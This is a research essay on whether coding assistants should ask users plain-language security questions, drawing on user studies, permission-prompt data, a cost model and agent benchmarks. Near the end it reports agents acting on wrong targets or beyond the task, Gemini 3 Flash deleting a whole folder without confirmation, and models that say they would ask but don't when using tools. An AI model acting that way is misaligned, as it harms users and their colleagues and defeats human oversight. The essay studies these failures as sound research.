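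People were also poor judges of their own habits. Of the 40 freelancers whom Yardim and colleagues had asked for secure storage, 31 said they would have provided it anyway. Only six of the 40 who weren't asked provided it. The 80 participants rated their understanding of security concepts at 5.7 out of 7 on average, but about half revealed a misconception about storing passwords. *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021) describes developers who stored passwords insecurely and thought they were following best practice.

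One freelancer in the 2019 study did ask his client whether he should store the passwords securely, in a message sent during the night. By the time the researchers saw the message, he had already submitted a version with readable passwords.

### Confidence in insecure code

Users who don't know the answer to a security question may not say so. The best-known evidence for this comes from Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* They gave 47 people, mostly students, five programming tasks. Thirty-three could use an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex, an early code-writing model, and 14 worked without it.

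One task resembles the upload function. Participants had to open a file whose path came from the user, but only if it was inside a folder called `/safedir`. Four of the 33 people with the assistant wrote a secure version, compared with four of the 14 without it. Codex's code typically checked only that the path began with `/safedir`. An attacker can get past this check with `/safedir/../passwords.txt`, which leads outside the folder.

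The group with the assistant wrote less secure code on four of the five tasks. On all five, they rated their code's security higher, on average, than the other group did. Participants who wrote insecure code also trusted the assistant more than those who wrote secure code. But the sample was small, and when Perry and colleagues combined the tasks and controlled for experience and training, the effect on security was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056).

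Codex is long obsolete, and later experiments don't support the idea that assistants make people write worse code. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, 44 professional developers each did one task with GitHub Copilot, running on GPT-4o, and another without it. Copilot had no significant effect on how secure their code was or how secure they believed it to be. Yardim and colleagues found that once somebody had asked for security, people who used assistants often did better than those who didn't.

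Developers still overestimate the security of their code, with or without AI. None of the programs in the Copilot experiment was fully secure. This was a strict standard, and every program for one of the tasks failed it because it didn't check that the server's certificate matched its name. Still, the developers disagreed in only 11 of 88 self-assessments that they had solved the task securely.

Warning people that a method is weak doesn't always help. Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior*, studied 76 freelancers, most of whom worked with an assistant rigged to recommend MD5 for passwords. Of those warned that the recommendation was insecure, 32% still accepted a weak method, often with confidence. An assistant that asks "Is MD5 acceptable here?" therefore can't rely much on a yes.

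### Who asks for code now

The people in these experiments were programmers or training to become programmers. Many users of coding assistants now work in other fields. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude could infer the user's occupation from the transcript in about 70% of sessions. Software and data workers were the largest group, followed by people in business and finance; arts, design and media; management; and the sciences. Outside software, the fastest-growing groups were managers, salespeople and lawyers.

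People who don't work in software get working code nearly as often as software workers do. Anthropic found that, among sessions that produced code, 34% of software workers' sessions and 29% of everyone else's ended in "verified success", meaning that the person achieved their goal and the transcript contained firm evidence of it, such as passing tests. Passing tests don't show that the code is secure. The analysis also didn't measure security knowledge, so it doesn't show how many people outside software could answer a question about security.

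Users' knowledge of the task mattered more than their occupation. Sessions by apparent novices reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users at an intermediate level or above. Expertise here means knowledge of the task, so one of Anthropic's examples of an expert is an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a script for reconciling accounts must enforce. That accountant may never have heard of path traversal, but probably knows that salaries are confidential and who in the company may see them.

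Users also tended to decide what to build and leave the details to Claude, making about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Choosing who may read a file is a planning decision, while the server's method of enforcing that rule is a detail. An assistant that asks users for the rule and works out the enforcement itself would therefore be asking for the kind of decision they already make.

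### Asking for facts

A security expert might ask the developer of the upload function the questions on the left. The questions in the middle cover much the same topics but require no knowledge of security.

| Expert question | Question about a plain fact | What the assistant can decide from the answer |
|---|---|---|
| "What is the trust boundary for the upload endpoint?" | "Who will be able to open the upload page? Could anyone outside the company, such as a job applicant?" | Whether to add strict limits on file size and type |
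| "Do downloads require object-level authorization?" | "Will people upload anything that some of their colleagues shouldn't read, such as salaries or medical notes?" | Whether to check permission for each file |
| "Does the authentication layer cover static files?" | "Please open a link to an existing file on a phone that isn't logged in, with the office Wi-Fi off. Does the file appear?" | Whether to move the files behind the login |

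The question about outsiders includes an example because people may otherwise consider only today's users. The question about confidential files is only about their contents, which the developer may know or can find out from colleagues. The assistant then works out that the download page needs a permission check. With the phone test, the developer looks at a result instead of answering a question about server configuration. The test works only if the portal already has files, and an error on the phone doesn't prove that the login caused it, because a firewall may be blocking outside connections.

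Vijayvargiya and colleagues' results give this approach some indirect support. One of their issues concerned unwanted spaces in a PDF. To answer GPT-5's questions, the user had to provide the intermediate file and say whether the spaces were explicit or came from the typesetting program's spacing rules, which the judge considered unanswerable. CLARITI's question called for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output, and the judge considered it answerable. The phone test resembles the request for screenshots, because the user only has to report what appears. But the evidence comes from simulated users and ordinary bugs, and the wording patterns are only correlations, because the researchers didn't test whether people answered the same question better when only its wording changed.

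The password experiments show that programmers misunderstand words like "hashed" and "encrypted", so an assistant should be wary of answers that depend on those words. But the experiments don't show that the same programmers would correctly report who can open a page. No one appears to have asked real users the same security question in both technical and plain wording, then compared their answers with the actual deployment. A company whose administrators could check the answers could run this experiment fairly easily.

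Users can get plain facts wrong too. In 2023, Yardim and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment with 21 students. ChatGPT recommended a strong password-hashing library to one participant, who had trouble installing it and wrote, "I cannot add libraries." ChatGPT treated this as a rule of the project and supplied a much weaker method. Judging from the screen recording, only the installation problem prevented him from using the library. If ChatGPT had asked what happened when he tried to add it, he could have pasted the error message.

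A plain question also doesn't help if the user has never had the information. The developer may not know whether the personnel department plans to use the upload page, however the assistant words the question. It therefore seems sensible to include "I'm not sure" among the possible answers, so that the developer doesn't have to guess. The assistant could then suggest whom to ask:

> Will people upload anything that some of their colleagues shouldn't read, such as salaries or medical notes? If you're not sure, the personnel department may know, and I can let only the person who uploaded a file open it until you find out.

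## How many questions and warnings do users tolerate?

A plain question about salaries helps only if the user reads it, and people who work with coding agents already have a lot to read. Before an action such as running a command or deleting a file, many agents show a *permission prompt*, which asks the user to approve that single action. Records of these prompts are the best available evidence of how people respond when an assistant keeps interrupting them. They are an imperfect guide to how people respond to questions, because a user can answer a prompt with one click, without supplying any information.

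### What users do with permission prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the assistant presents for approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review prompts badly. The approval rate alone doesn't show that, because most prompts probably concern routine commands, and a user who read each one carefully and found nothing wrong would approve them all.

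To test whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Real users refuse 3% of all prompts. If the testers refused harmless prompts at the same rate, then after 50 prompts they were only about two percentage points more likely to refuse a dangerous command than a harmless one.

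The testers worked in a test environment where none of their own files were at risk, which may have made them less careful than a developer on a real project. Knowing that they were being evaluated, though not on what, may have had the opposite effect. The decline over a session fits *habituation*, in which people pay less attention to a signal the more often they see it. But testers who had already answered 50 prompts may also have been tired, or they may have been people who clicked faster from the start.

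Many users turn off permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. This is better evidence of impatience than the approval rate, because these users chose to stop the interruptions. Users may do the same to an assistant that asks too many questions, by adding "don't ask me questions" to an instruction file.

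For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they handle permission requests. Of those surveyed, 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

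About 77% of respondents said they look more closely when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. These figures are self-reported, and the tester study gives some reason to doubt them. Most testers approved the dangerous command even though it should have been both risky and unexpected.

### Why a plan may get more attention

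Users usually see a plan before the work starts, whereas they may have to answer dozens or hundreds of permission prompts a day, often in the middle of something else. A plan also describes in ordinary language what the user will get. Rejecting a plan wastes little work because no code exists yet, and it may be the easiest way to change one step, but refusing a command can leave a job half done. These explanations are all plausible, but Anthropic's figures don't distinguish between them.

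Rejecting a plan doesn't necessarily mean the user read it carefully, either. A user might see a wrong file name and send the plan back without reading further, or object to the choice of library and miss that the uploads folder is open to the public. Another user may study the whole plan and approve it. The 39% shows that people often want something changed, but not that they check plans for security.

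Even so, a plan seems a better place than a permission prompt to raise a security question. Suppose an assistant asks permission to run `mkdir /srv/www/uploads`. If the web server publishes everything under `/srv/www`, approving the command may let strangers read the salary list, but few users would recognize that from the prompt. A plan can put the same decision in words they understand:

> I'll save each upload in a private folder and return a link. Any logged-in colleague will be able to open any file. Is that all right, or will people upload things like salary lists?

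A survey of 203 people who use coding agents offers some indirect support for giving people something concrete to check. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found that developers who inspected *diffs*, line-by-line comparisons of old and new code, were less likely to approve certain risky actions without close review. These included reading secrets and running destructive commands. Careful people may do both, so the survey can't establish that inspecting diffs caused the closer review.

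### When people welcome an interruption

Timing affects whether people respond. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) added a feature to JetBrains' code editor Fleet that offered, unprompted, to improve the quality of users' code. Fifteen professional developers completed five days with it during their normal work. The logs, which also covered a few people who dropped out, recorded 229 offers.

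Developers were most receptive just after a commit, when they opened 52% of 155 suggestions. They opened 31% of the 39 suggestions that appeared after they had declined an AI edit, and dismissed 62%. One developer compared these suggestions to advertising.

Kuo and colleagues conclude that people prefer interruptions at natural breaks in their work to interruptions in the middle of a task. That may well be right, but the experiment can't separate the effect of bad timing from that of a bad first impression, because someone who has just declined the AI's edit also has a reason not to want more of its advice.

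The feature also offered help when a developer's request to the AI was ambiguous. These offers are the study's closest equivalent to clarifying questions. Developers opened 46% of the 35 offers, dismissed 23% and ignored 31%. If developers answered clarifying questions no more often than they opened these offers, more than half the questions would go unanswered. But the feature's suggestions were optional, while an assistant that asks before starting work can wait for a reply.

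Engagement stayed steady over the five days, which the researchers take as a sign that repeated exposure didn't reduce the value of the suggestions after commits. But the number of machines in use fell from 18 to eight over the same period. If the people who disliked the interruptions left first, engagement would look steady even if many users had lost patience.

An earlier laboratory study found a similar effect of timing. In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Lazaro and colleagues (2025) built Codellaborator, a GPT-4 programming assistant that could start conversations and edit code without being asked. Eighteen computer science students used three versions of it for short Python tasks. Of 398 unprompted interventions, students engaged with 53%, ignored or missed 35%, and found 12% disruptive.

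Students engaged with 73% of interventions after a multi-line paste and 67% of those after a test run of the program. Interventions after a completed block of code worked less well, even though that is also a natural break, apparently because many of them only acknowledged the work and offered more help. Students ignored about half of those messages.

The designers had also assumed that someone who stopped typing for 30 seconds had attention to spare, but students said they were often thinking at those moments. An assistant therefore can't assume that a pause is a good time to ask about the salary list.

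On a seven-point scale, students rated disruption at 1.6 for the version of the assistant that only answered requests and 4.6 for the one that spoke up by itself. A third version, which also spoke up but used a visible cursor to show what it was doing, scored 3.8. The difference between 4.6 and 3.8 could be due to chance.

Many students said they preferred to be left alone while writing code, but the counts don't clearly support this, since writing code accounted for 33% of the disruptions and 38% of all interactions. The difference is clearer for debugging, which accounted for 7% of the disruptions and 26% of the interactions. Students generally expected and wanted help when they were looking at an error message.

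For the upload function, one natural break comes right after the user sends the request, when they have finished describing the task and are waiting for a response. Another comes just before a commit, but an answer about who can read the files may then be too late to change the design easily. Neither study tested security questions, so any advice about when to ask them is extrapolated from suggestions about ordinary code.

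### Why Claude Code stops and why users interrupt it

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines questions that Claude Code asked in real use. Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 human interruptions by cause. A turn is the work the assistant does between starting and stopping. The table gives the most common causes.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Why users interrupted it |
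|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches (35%) | To supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results (21%) | It was slow, hanging or excessive (17%) |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%) | They had enough help to continue alone (7%) |
| To request missing credentials or access (12%) | They wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) |
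| To get approval before acting (11%) | To change the requirements (5%) |

Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. None of the categories is specifically about security, although a choice between approaches could easily be about who may open a link.

In nearly a third of the interruptions, users gave the assistant missing context or corrected it. Some of these users might have preferred an earlier question, but the data don't show whether they could have answered it before they saw the mistake.

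Annoyance at questions isn't among the common reasons users interrupt, but they may still dislike being asked. An assistant that asks a question has already stopped, so the user has nothing to interrupt. A user tired of questions would be more likely to answer hastily or abandon the session, and the analysis counts neither. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

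People also supervised differently as they gained experience. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for those with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. If Anthropic's interpretation is right, these users may prefer correcting a visible assumption to answering a series of questions, although the analysis didn't compare the two.

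### How many false alarms people accept

Long before AI assistants, programmers dealt with unwanted warnings from *static analyzers*, which search code for likely bugs without running it and often flag code that is fine. Christakis and Bird (2016), in *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis*, asked 375 Microsoft developers how many false alarms they would tolerate.

| Share of warnings that are false | Developers who would accept it |
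|---|---|
| Up to 5% | 90% |
| Up to 15% | 47% |
| Up to 20% | 24% |

These are stated limits, and in practice people may tolerate more from a tool they like, or less on a bad day. The developers were split almost evenly between wanting fewer false alarms and wanting fewer missed problems. One said that many people on the team ignored their analyzer because of its false alarms.

Google based its limits for warnings on how developers responded to them. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, which describes the company's practice as of January 2018, defines an *effective false positive* as a warning after which the developer took no positive action. This includes correct warnings that the developer didn't understand and didn't act on.

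Google allowed more effective false positives from warnings that disrupted people less. A check that stopped a program from compiling could have none. Up to 10% of an analyzer's comments during code review could be effective false positives, because developers expect reviewers' feedback to be imperfect and are already examining the code critically. Reviewers could mark a comment "Please fix" or "Not useful", and if the ratio of these responses suggested that an analyzer had passed the limit, Google switched it off until its owners improved it.

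One check at Google warned when a text-formatting function received too many values. About once a week, a developer mistakenly reported that the warning was wrong. The function accepted only the placeholder `%s`, and these developers had used others. The complaints stopped once the message was reworded to include this explanation. When developers seem intolerant of warnings, they may sometimes be reacting to bad wording.

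An assistant could apply similar limits to its questions and notes. A clarifying question that holds up the work resembles a compile error, so it should be rare and nearly always relevant. An assumption note is more like a code review comment, which the user can read and carry on. Assistants may still find the limit hard to meet. About a quarter of the first findings from CREED, Liu and Böhme's tool, were false alarms, a higher rate than about three quarters of the Microsoft developers said they would accept. The rate could be higher still by Google's definition, because a real flaw would also count as a false alarm if the user took no action on it, for example because it doesn't matter on their own laptop.

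But these limits don't apply directly to questions. Suppose one upload tool in five will hold confidential files. A warning that the files need restricted access would be wrong four times out of five. Asking whether the files are confidential would get a "no" just as often, but each "no" would let the assistant leave out the permission checks. The user may not see that benefit, particularly if the assistant doesn't explain what the answer changed.

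Developers may be willing to supply information if they get something for it. In Christakis and Bird's Microsoft survey, 79% said they would write at least one kind of formal statement about their code, such as a condition that must hold when a function starts, if this improved the analyzer's results. Writing such a statement takes more work than answering whether job applicants can open a page, but developers who say yes in a survey may not follow through.

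The best-known comparison is with web browsers' warnings about unsafe sites. Salerno and colleagues cite research on browser warnings and other security dialogs, which found that a warning's design affected how people responded and that repeated exposure could reduce their attention. They see a similar pattern in developers who click through permission prompts. Users might keep paying attention to clarifying questions for longer, because a question can mention their own files, while a browser shows much the same warning each time. That advantage would probably disappear if an assistant asked "Who can reach this?" about every function it wrote.

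### What nobody has measured

The closest evidence on security questions is again the survey by Wu and colleagues, which ran in August and September 2026. Of the 203 respondents, 65% wanted an agent to check in with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. The upload request could fall into both categories. But the 65% figure also covers code that is critical or in production, and people who want a check-in may expect to give a quick approval rather than answer a question about colleagues' salaries.

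The same people's reported habits are a reason not to take these preferences at face value. About 64% often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share was 70% among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, and 43% among those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions.

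Among people who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others. That small difference could be due to chance.

Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment that shows a similar conflict. Its 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. When they could write rules in advance, they set most of them to "ask". Yet in most cases where an agent overstepped, a person had explicitly approved the action at the time.

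Tolerance probably also varies a lot from person to person. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much independence they gave their agents in 11 kinds of work, from planning to testing. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in their answers, and differences between kinds of work only about 2%. If patience with questions follows the same pattern, an assistant would do better to adjust to each user than to apply one limit to everyone.

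No published experiment appears to have tested how many security questions a coding assistant can ask before people stop paying attention. The existing studies measured approvals, dismissals and stated preferences. A developer who approves prompts without reading them might still think carefully about a question on salaries, or might start out answering such questions carefully but be answering at random by the tenth.

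A company with its own coding assistant could measure how many questions developers tolerate by randomly assigning them to receive none, one or several per task on their real projects. The test would need to count the developers who drop out and run for weeks, since five days is too short to see who eventually turns the questions off. The company would also need to check developers' answers against how the software is actually deployed. A careless answer such as "only colleagues can open it" can do more harm than no answer, because an assistant that relies on it will leave out protections it might otherwise have added.

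## When is a question worth its cost, and who pays for a wrong guess?

Answering a clarifying question takes the user's time. Without an answer, the assistant may leave out protection that the software needs or add protection that gets in the user's way. Whether to ask depends on how likely these mistakes are and how serious they would be. The model below compares them using made-up numbers, because nobody appears to have measured the real ones for coding assistants.

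### A small model

Suppose the upload function will run either in a hostile setting, such as a public site, or in a safe one, such as the user's laptop. The model has five quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the deployment is hostile.
- *L* is the average loss from unprotected code in a hostile deployment, counting the sites that nobody ever attacks.
- *H* is the cost of needless hardening in a safe deployment.
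- *q* is the cost of asking a question.
- *a* is the chance that the user gives a useful answer.

The expected loss is *pL* for unprotected code, which does harm only if the deployment is hostile, and (1 − *p*)*H* for hardening, which is wasted only if the deployment is safe. An assistant that doesn't ask should choose the option with the smaller expected loss, *m*.

An assistant that asks pays *q* straight away. With probability *a* it learns the answer, writes the right code and pays nothing more. Otherwise it has to guess after all and pays *m*. Asking therefore costs *q* + (1 − *a*)*m*, and it beats guessing when

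*q* + (1 − *a*)*m* < *m*, or more simply *q* < *am*.

In the table, all costs are in minutes, with *p* = 0.2, *L* = 1,000, *q* = 5 and *a* = 0.6.

| Policy | Hardening is a small nuisance (*H* = 5) | Hardening is a serious obstacle (*H* = 120) |
|---|---|---|
| Write unprotected code | 200 | 200 |
| Harden | 4 | 96 |
| Ask first | 6.6 | 43.4 |

File names the program generates might belong in the middle column, since the laptop owner loses a few minutes looking for a picture. The full public version belongs in the right column, because the owner could spend two hours removing accounts and checks.

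When *H* is 5, asking is not worth it at any value of *p*, and hardening is the better guess unless *p* is below about 0.5%. Needless hardening wastes at most five minutes, so a question that gets a useful answer 60% of the time saves at most three minutes on average. When *H* is 120, asking is the best policy for any *p* between about 1% and 93%. The assistant can therefore decide well with only a rough idea of how likely a hostile deployment is, but it needs a better idea of how much the hardening would get in the user's way.

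Decision theorists define the value of information as how much an answer is expected to improve a decision. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to AI agents. The agent lists possible questions, estimates how much each would improve its final choice, and subtracts the cost of asking. If the result for the best question is positive, the agent asks it, updates its beliefs and repeats the calculation.

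A common alternative is to ask whenever the model's confidence falls below a fixed level. That rule would treat the two columns of the table alike, because *p* is the same in both. In tests with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the value-of-information method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The tasks were guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, so the result doesn't show that the method works for security. The method also relied on the model's own probability estimates, so an assistant that never considers that strangers might reach the upload page would set *p* to zero and calculate no value in asking.

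### Adding an assumption note

A note can reduce the expected loss from a wrong guess. Let *r* be the chance that the user reads the note and acts on it correctly. If we ignore the few minutes this takes, the expected loss from unprotected code with a note is (1 − *r*)*pL*.

If one user in five responds, as with ChatGPT's security remarks in shared conversations, the time lost is 160 minutes. If 73% respond, as with the programmers who saw warnings from a cryptography library, it is 54 minutes. When *H* is 120, *r* must exceed 78% for the note to lose less time than a question.

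A note on hardened code needs less attention from the user. Its expected loss is (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*)*H*, which falls below the loss from asking once *r* exceeds about 55%. That level may also be easier to reach, because a laptop owner whose first upload fails has a reason to read the note.

### What the model leaves out

Users sometimes give wrong answers. If one in ten of the answers the assistant relies on is wrong, in both hostile and safe deployments, then with *H* at 120 the time lost when the assistant asks rises from 43 to 61 minutes, still well below the 96 minutes for hardening. About two thirds of the increase comes from hostile deployments that the user describes as safe. Asking loses its advantage over hardening only when about 30% of the answers are wrong.

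*CAPTURE* (2026) makes a similar calculation for agents that learn users' preferences, with a fixed penalty per question and a fixed chance of a wrong answer. It cautions that the calculation is not evidence of how accurate real answers are. The password experiments suggest that error rates of 30% are quite possible for technical questions, though rates may be lower for questions about plain facts.

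The model also treats each question separately. In practice, a second question may burden the user more than the first and get a worse answer, since people seem to become less attentive as prompts accumulate. But one answer can also make several other questions unnecessary. If the user says that only they will run the script, the assistant doesn't need to ask about file types, size limits or who may read each file.

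Hardened code isn't perfectly safe, and a correct answer to a question doesn't guarantee correct code, so hardening and asking both cost more than the table shows.

The assistant can often improve its guess by searching the project first, which takes none of the user's time. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 real sessions with coding agents. The first instruction left out necessary requirements in 56% of them, but the agent could have inferred from the project itself 52% of the useful requirements that users added later.

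### How many applications go public, and how safe they are

The nearest thing to a measurement of *p* is in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026). Vibe coding means describing an application in ordinary language and leaving an AI agent to build it. The researchers searched GitHub for projects made with Claude Code or Lovable, a vibe-coding platform for web applications. They kept 9,041 projects in which AI had written at least 90% of the code and made at least 90% of the commits. Of these, 1,007 (11%) contained a working link to a live deployment.

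The true share could be higher, because people can deploy an application later or without putting the link in its repository. It could be lower for coding requests in general, because many requests are for scripts that run only on the user's own computer. Nearly all of these projects were web applications, and the researchers excluded very small ones.

If *p* were 11% and *H* were 120, the expected loss would be 110 minutes with unprotected code, 107 with hardened code, and about 48 if the assistant asked. A question helps most in cases like this, where the assistant has almost no basis for choosing between the two kinds of code.

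The researchers then audited 200 of the deployed web applications. Four combinations of AI agents and security instructions searched each one for flaws, and two of the researchers checked every remaining candidate against the code and the live site. They confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities and rated 66% of them high or critical. At least one vulnerability appeared in 182 of the applications (91%). Broken access control, which includes missing permission checks, was the most common kind and affected 64% of the applications.

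These figures are alarming, but they don't measure *L*. A severity rating describes what an attacker could do, and the study didn't count how many of the applications had been attacked. The sample is also limited to open-source projects, whose code an attacker can read.

A further experiment suggests that a few words about deployment can make an agent much less likely to reintroduce a vulnerability. The researchers took 70 of the vulnerabilities, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, and had an agent running on GPT-5.6 Terra redo the same task. With a short, non-expert prompt, the flaw came back in 54 of 210 runs (26%). When the prompt also asked for code that was "ready for production", it came back in 23 (11%).

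A user could give that answer in seconds. But when the prompt contained detailed technical instructions, the flaw came back in 46% of runs, apparently because the agent followed the instructions more literally and used less of its own judgment. This supports asking where the software will run and letting the assistant work out the consequences.

### When other people bear the loss

The user bears the burden of answering a question or dealing with needless hardening, but unprotected code may harm other people. In the vibe-coding study, broken access control in a health care provider's platform exposed a large amount of customer information.

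The model can include other people if *L* is split into the user's own loss and everyone else's. If a leak of the salary list makes the developer lose 40 minutes and each of 96 colleagues lose ten, the total is the same 1,000 minutes. With *H* at 120, the choice depends on whose minutes count.

| Policy | Expected cost to the developer | Expected cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Write unprotected code | 8 | 200 |
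| Harden | 96 | 96 |
| Ask first | 8.2 | 43.4 |

If the question gets no useful answer, the assistant makes the guess that is expected to take less time from whoever is being counted. Developers who consider only their own time should tell the assistant to skip both the question and the hardening. This saves them about 12 seconds on average compared with asking, but everyone together loses more than two and a half hours. When *H* is only 5, hardening takes four minutes of the developer's time and unprotected code takes eight, so even a selfish developer should want the hardening.

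Minutes are a crude measure of harm. A colleague whose salary leaks may lose little time but still suffer a good deal, and no amount of time saved makes up for publishing someone's medical record. The example shows how the incentives diverge, but it doesn't show how large real losses are.

### Herley's defense of users who ignore advice

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, makes a well-known argument for trusting the user's own calculation. He argues that people who choose weak passwords and click through warnings are rational to ignore most security advice, because the effort of following it outweighs the harm it prevents. The usual explanations for this behavior had been laziness and ignorance.

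Everybody who follows a piece of advice spends time on it every day, but only the few who would have become victims benefit. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends ten hours clearing up. That is an average of six minutes per user per year, so advice that prevented every attack would be worth following only if it took less than about one second a day.

Checking web addresses to avoid phishing, in which a fake site tricks people into revealing a password, also takes more time than it saves. Herley estimated that 0.37% of users fell for phishing each year. If each victim lost ten hours, the average loss was 2.2 minutes per user per year. Checking addresses for a minute a day would take 365 minutes a year, about 164 times as long. Victims seldom lost money, because American banks generally repaid them.

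Herley blamed security experts for two mistakes. They treated users' time as free, although an hour from each of the 180 million American adults online was worth $2.6 billion at twice the minimum wage. They also justified their advice by the worst possible outcome, although users experience the average one. If an attack hits one user in a thousand, the worst-case harm is a thousand times the average harm.

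This criticism applies to coding assistants too. An assistant that set *L* to the worst leak it could imagine would ask about everything or harden everything. Herley's argument is also strong when the user bears the whole loss, so a laptop owner who refuses to discuss path traversal is probably being sensible.

Herley's argument doesn't carry over to the salary list. Herley's users mainly risked their own time, and the bank usually covered any lost money. The developer of an upload tool is deciding for 96 colleagues, who can't accept or refuse the risk because they don't know about it. Answering a question about the tool also takes less effort than following phishing advice, which millions of people have to do every day to protect a few. One person answers the question once, and the answer may protect everybody who uses the tool.

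Herley's test, applied to everyone affected, therefore supports asking the developer. He compared total costs with total benefits across all users, as the right-hand column of the last table does. He denied that most security advice was bad or that people should ignore it. He also stressed how little anybody knew about how often attacks succeed, which is a problem for both sides, because nobody can say how many salary lists leak through small internal tools.

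A wrong guess can also harm outsiders when security isn't at issue. Liu, Liu and colleagues give the example of a shop owner who asks an agent to add automatic retries because the checkout keeps timing out. The shop's records show that most of the timed-out payments went through and only the confirmation was lost. An agent that follows the request literally will charge customers twice.

A reasonable rule would be to let users waive protection against their own losses, but to check before letting them waive protection for other people. If a user says "skip the questions, it's just for me", the assistant can comply. If the project stores customers' records, the assistant should harden the code or ask, even if the user is impatient. The user may still have the authority to decide, as a company's owner often does, but the assistant should make sure they know whose data is at risk.

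### Do agents ask more when more is at stake?

In the model, a larger *L* makes unprotected code more harmful, so an assistant should be less willing to go ahead without asking or hardening the code. People behave somewhat like this. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) gave about 120 people short scenarios in which a friend or colleague told them to do something. A mistake meant opening the wrong kitchen cabinet in some scenarios and breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer in others.

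Participants rated how likely they were to ask a clarifying question, on a scale from 0 to 100. More serious consequences of error raised the rating by an estimated 4.5 points, and ambiguity raised it by about 20. The researchers explain both effects by *expected regret*, the amount a person stands to lose by acting now instead of with full information. This is *m* in the model above.

Coding agents were less sensitive to damage in UnderSpecBench, a July 2026 benchmark from *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues). It has 69 tasks in running software systems, such as deleting old branches of a project or rolling back a release, each worded in 32 ways. The wordings varied in how clearly they stated the action and identified the target, and in whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to a shared or live system. The files and tools stayed the same, and the agents could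 act without approval.

Five combinations of agent and model took part, using Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4. The table pools their results.

| Possible damage | Runs in which the agent acted | Runs in which it refused |
|---|---|---|
| Contained | 65.5% | 0.5% |
| Shared or live system | 64.0% | 1.0% |

The agents asked more questions when the target was unclear, but hardly more when the possible damage was greater. Claude Code with Haiku 4.5, for example, asked in 42% of the low-damage runs and 47% of the high-damage ones. Ji and colleagues suggest that an unclear target gives an agent an obvious question, such as which branch to delete, while danger alone doesn't show which fact is missing. If so, the upload request is a hard case, because nothing in it is obviously ambiguous.

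Caution would have been justified, because in 56% to 68% of the runs where the agent acted, depending on the combination, it affected the wrong target or went further than necessary. The share of actions that were correct and confined to the task fell from 68% when the target was fully specified to 9% when it was most ambiguous.

The benchmark tested small or older models on using software rather than writing it. An agent that deletes the wrong branch without hesitating might still add a permission check to an upload page. The comparison also had only two levels of damage, and the agents had to infer the level from wording.

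Results for newer models are more mixed. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, pairs of scenarios meant to differ in a single feature. Each model had to decide whether to carry out a proposed action, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Raising the stakes made some models up to 65 percentage points less likely to act and had no effect on at least one. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference, though a result can be visible to other people without harming them.

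More than half of the pairs that tested stakes or reversibility also changed something else by accident. Without those pairs, the effect of higher stakes on GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 42 to 12 points, while the effect on Opus 4.8 rose to 100. Such large swings make it unwise to rely on any single figure.

Every model stopped to ask less often when it carried out the task with tools than when it judged a proposed action. One model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. So an assistant that says it would check before exposing a salary list may not check while writing the code. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes how Gemini 3 Flash permanently deleted every file in a documents folder without asking for confirmation, because the last part of an otherwise modest instruction told it to.

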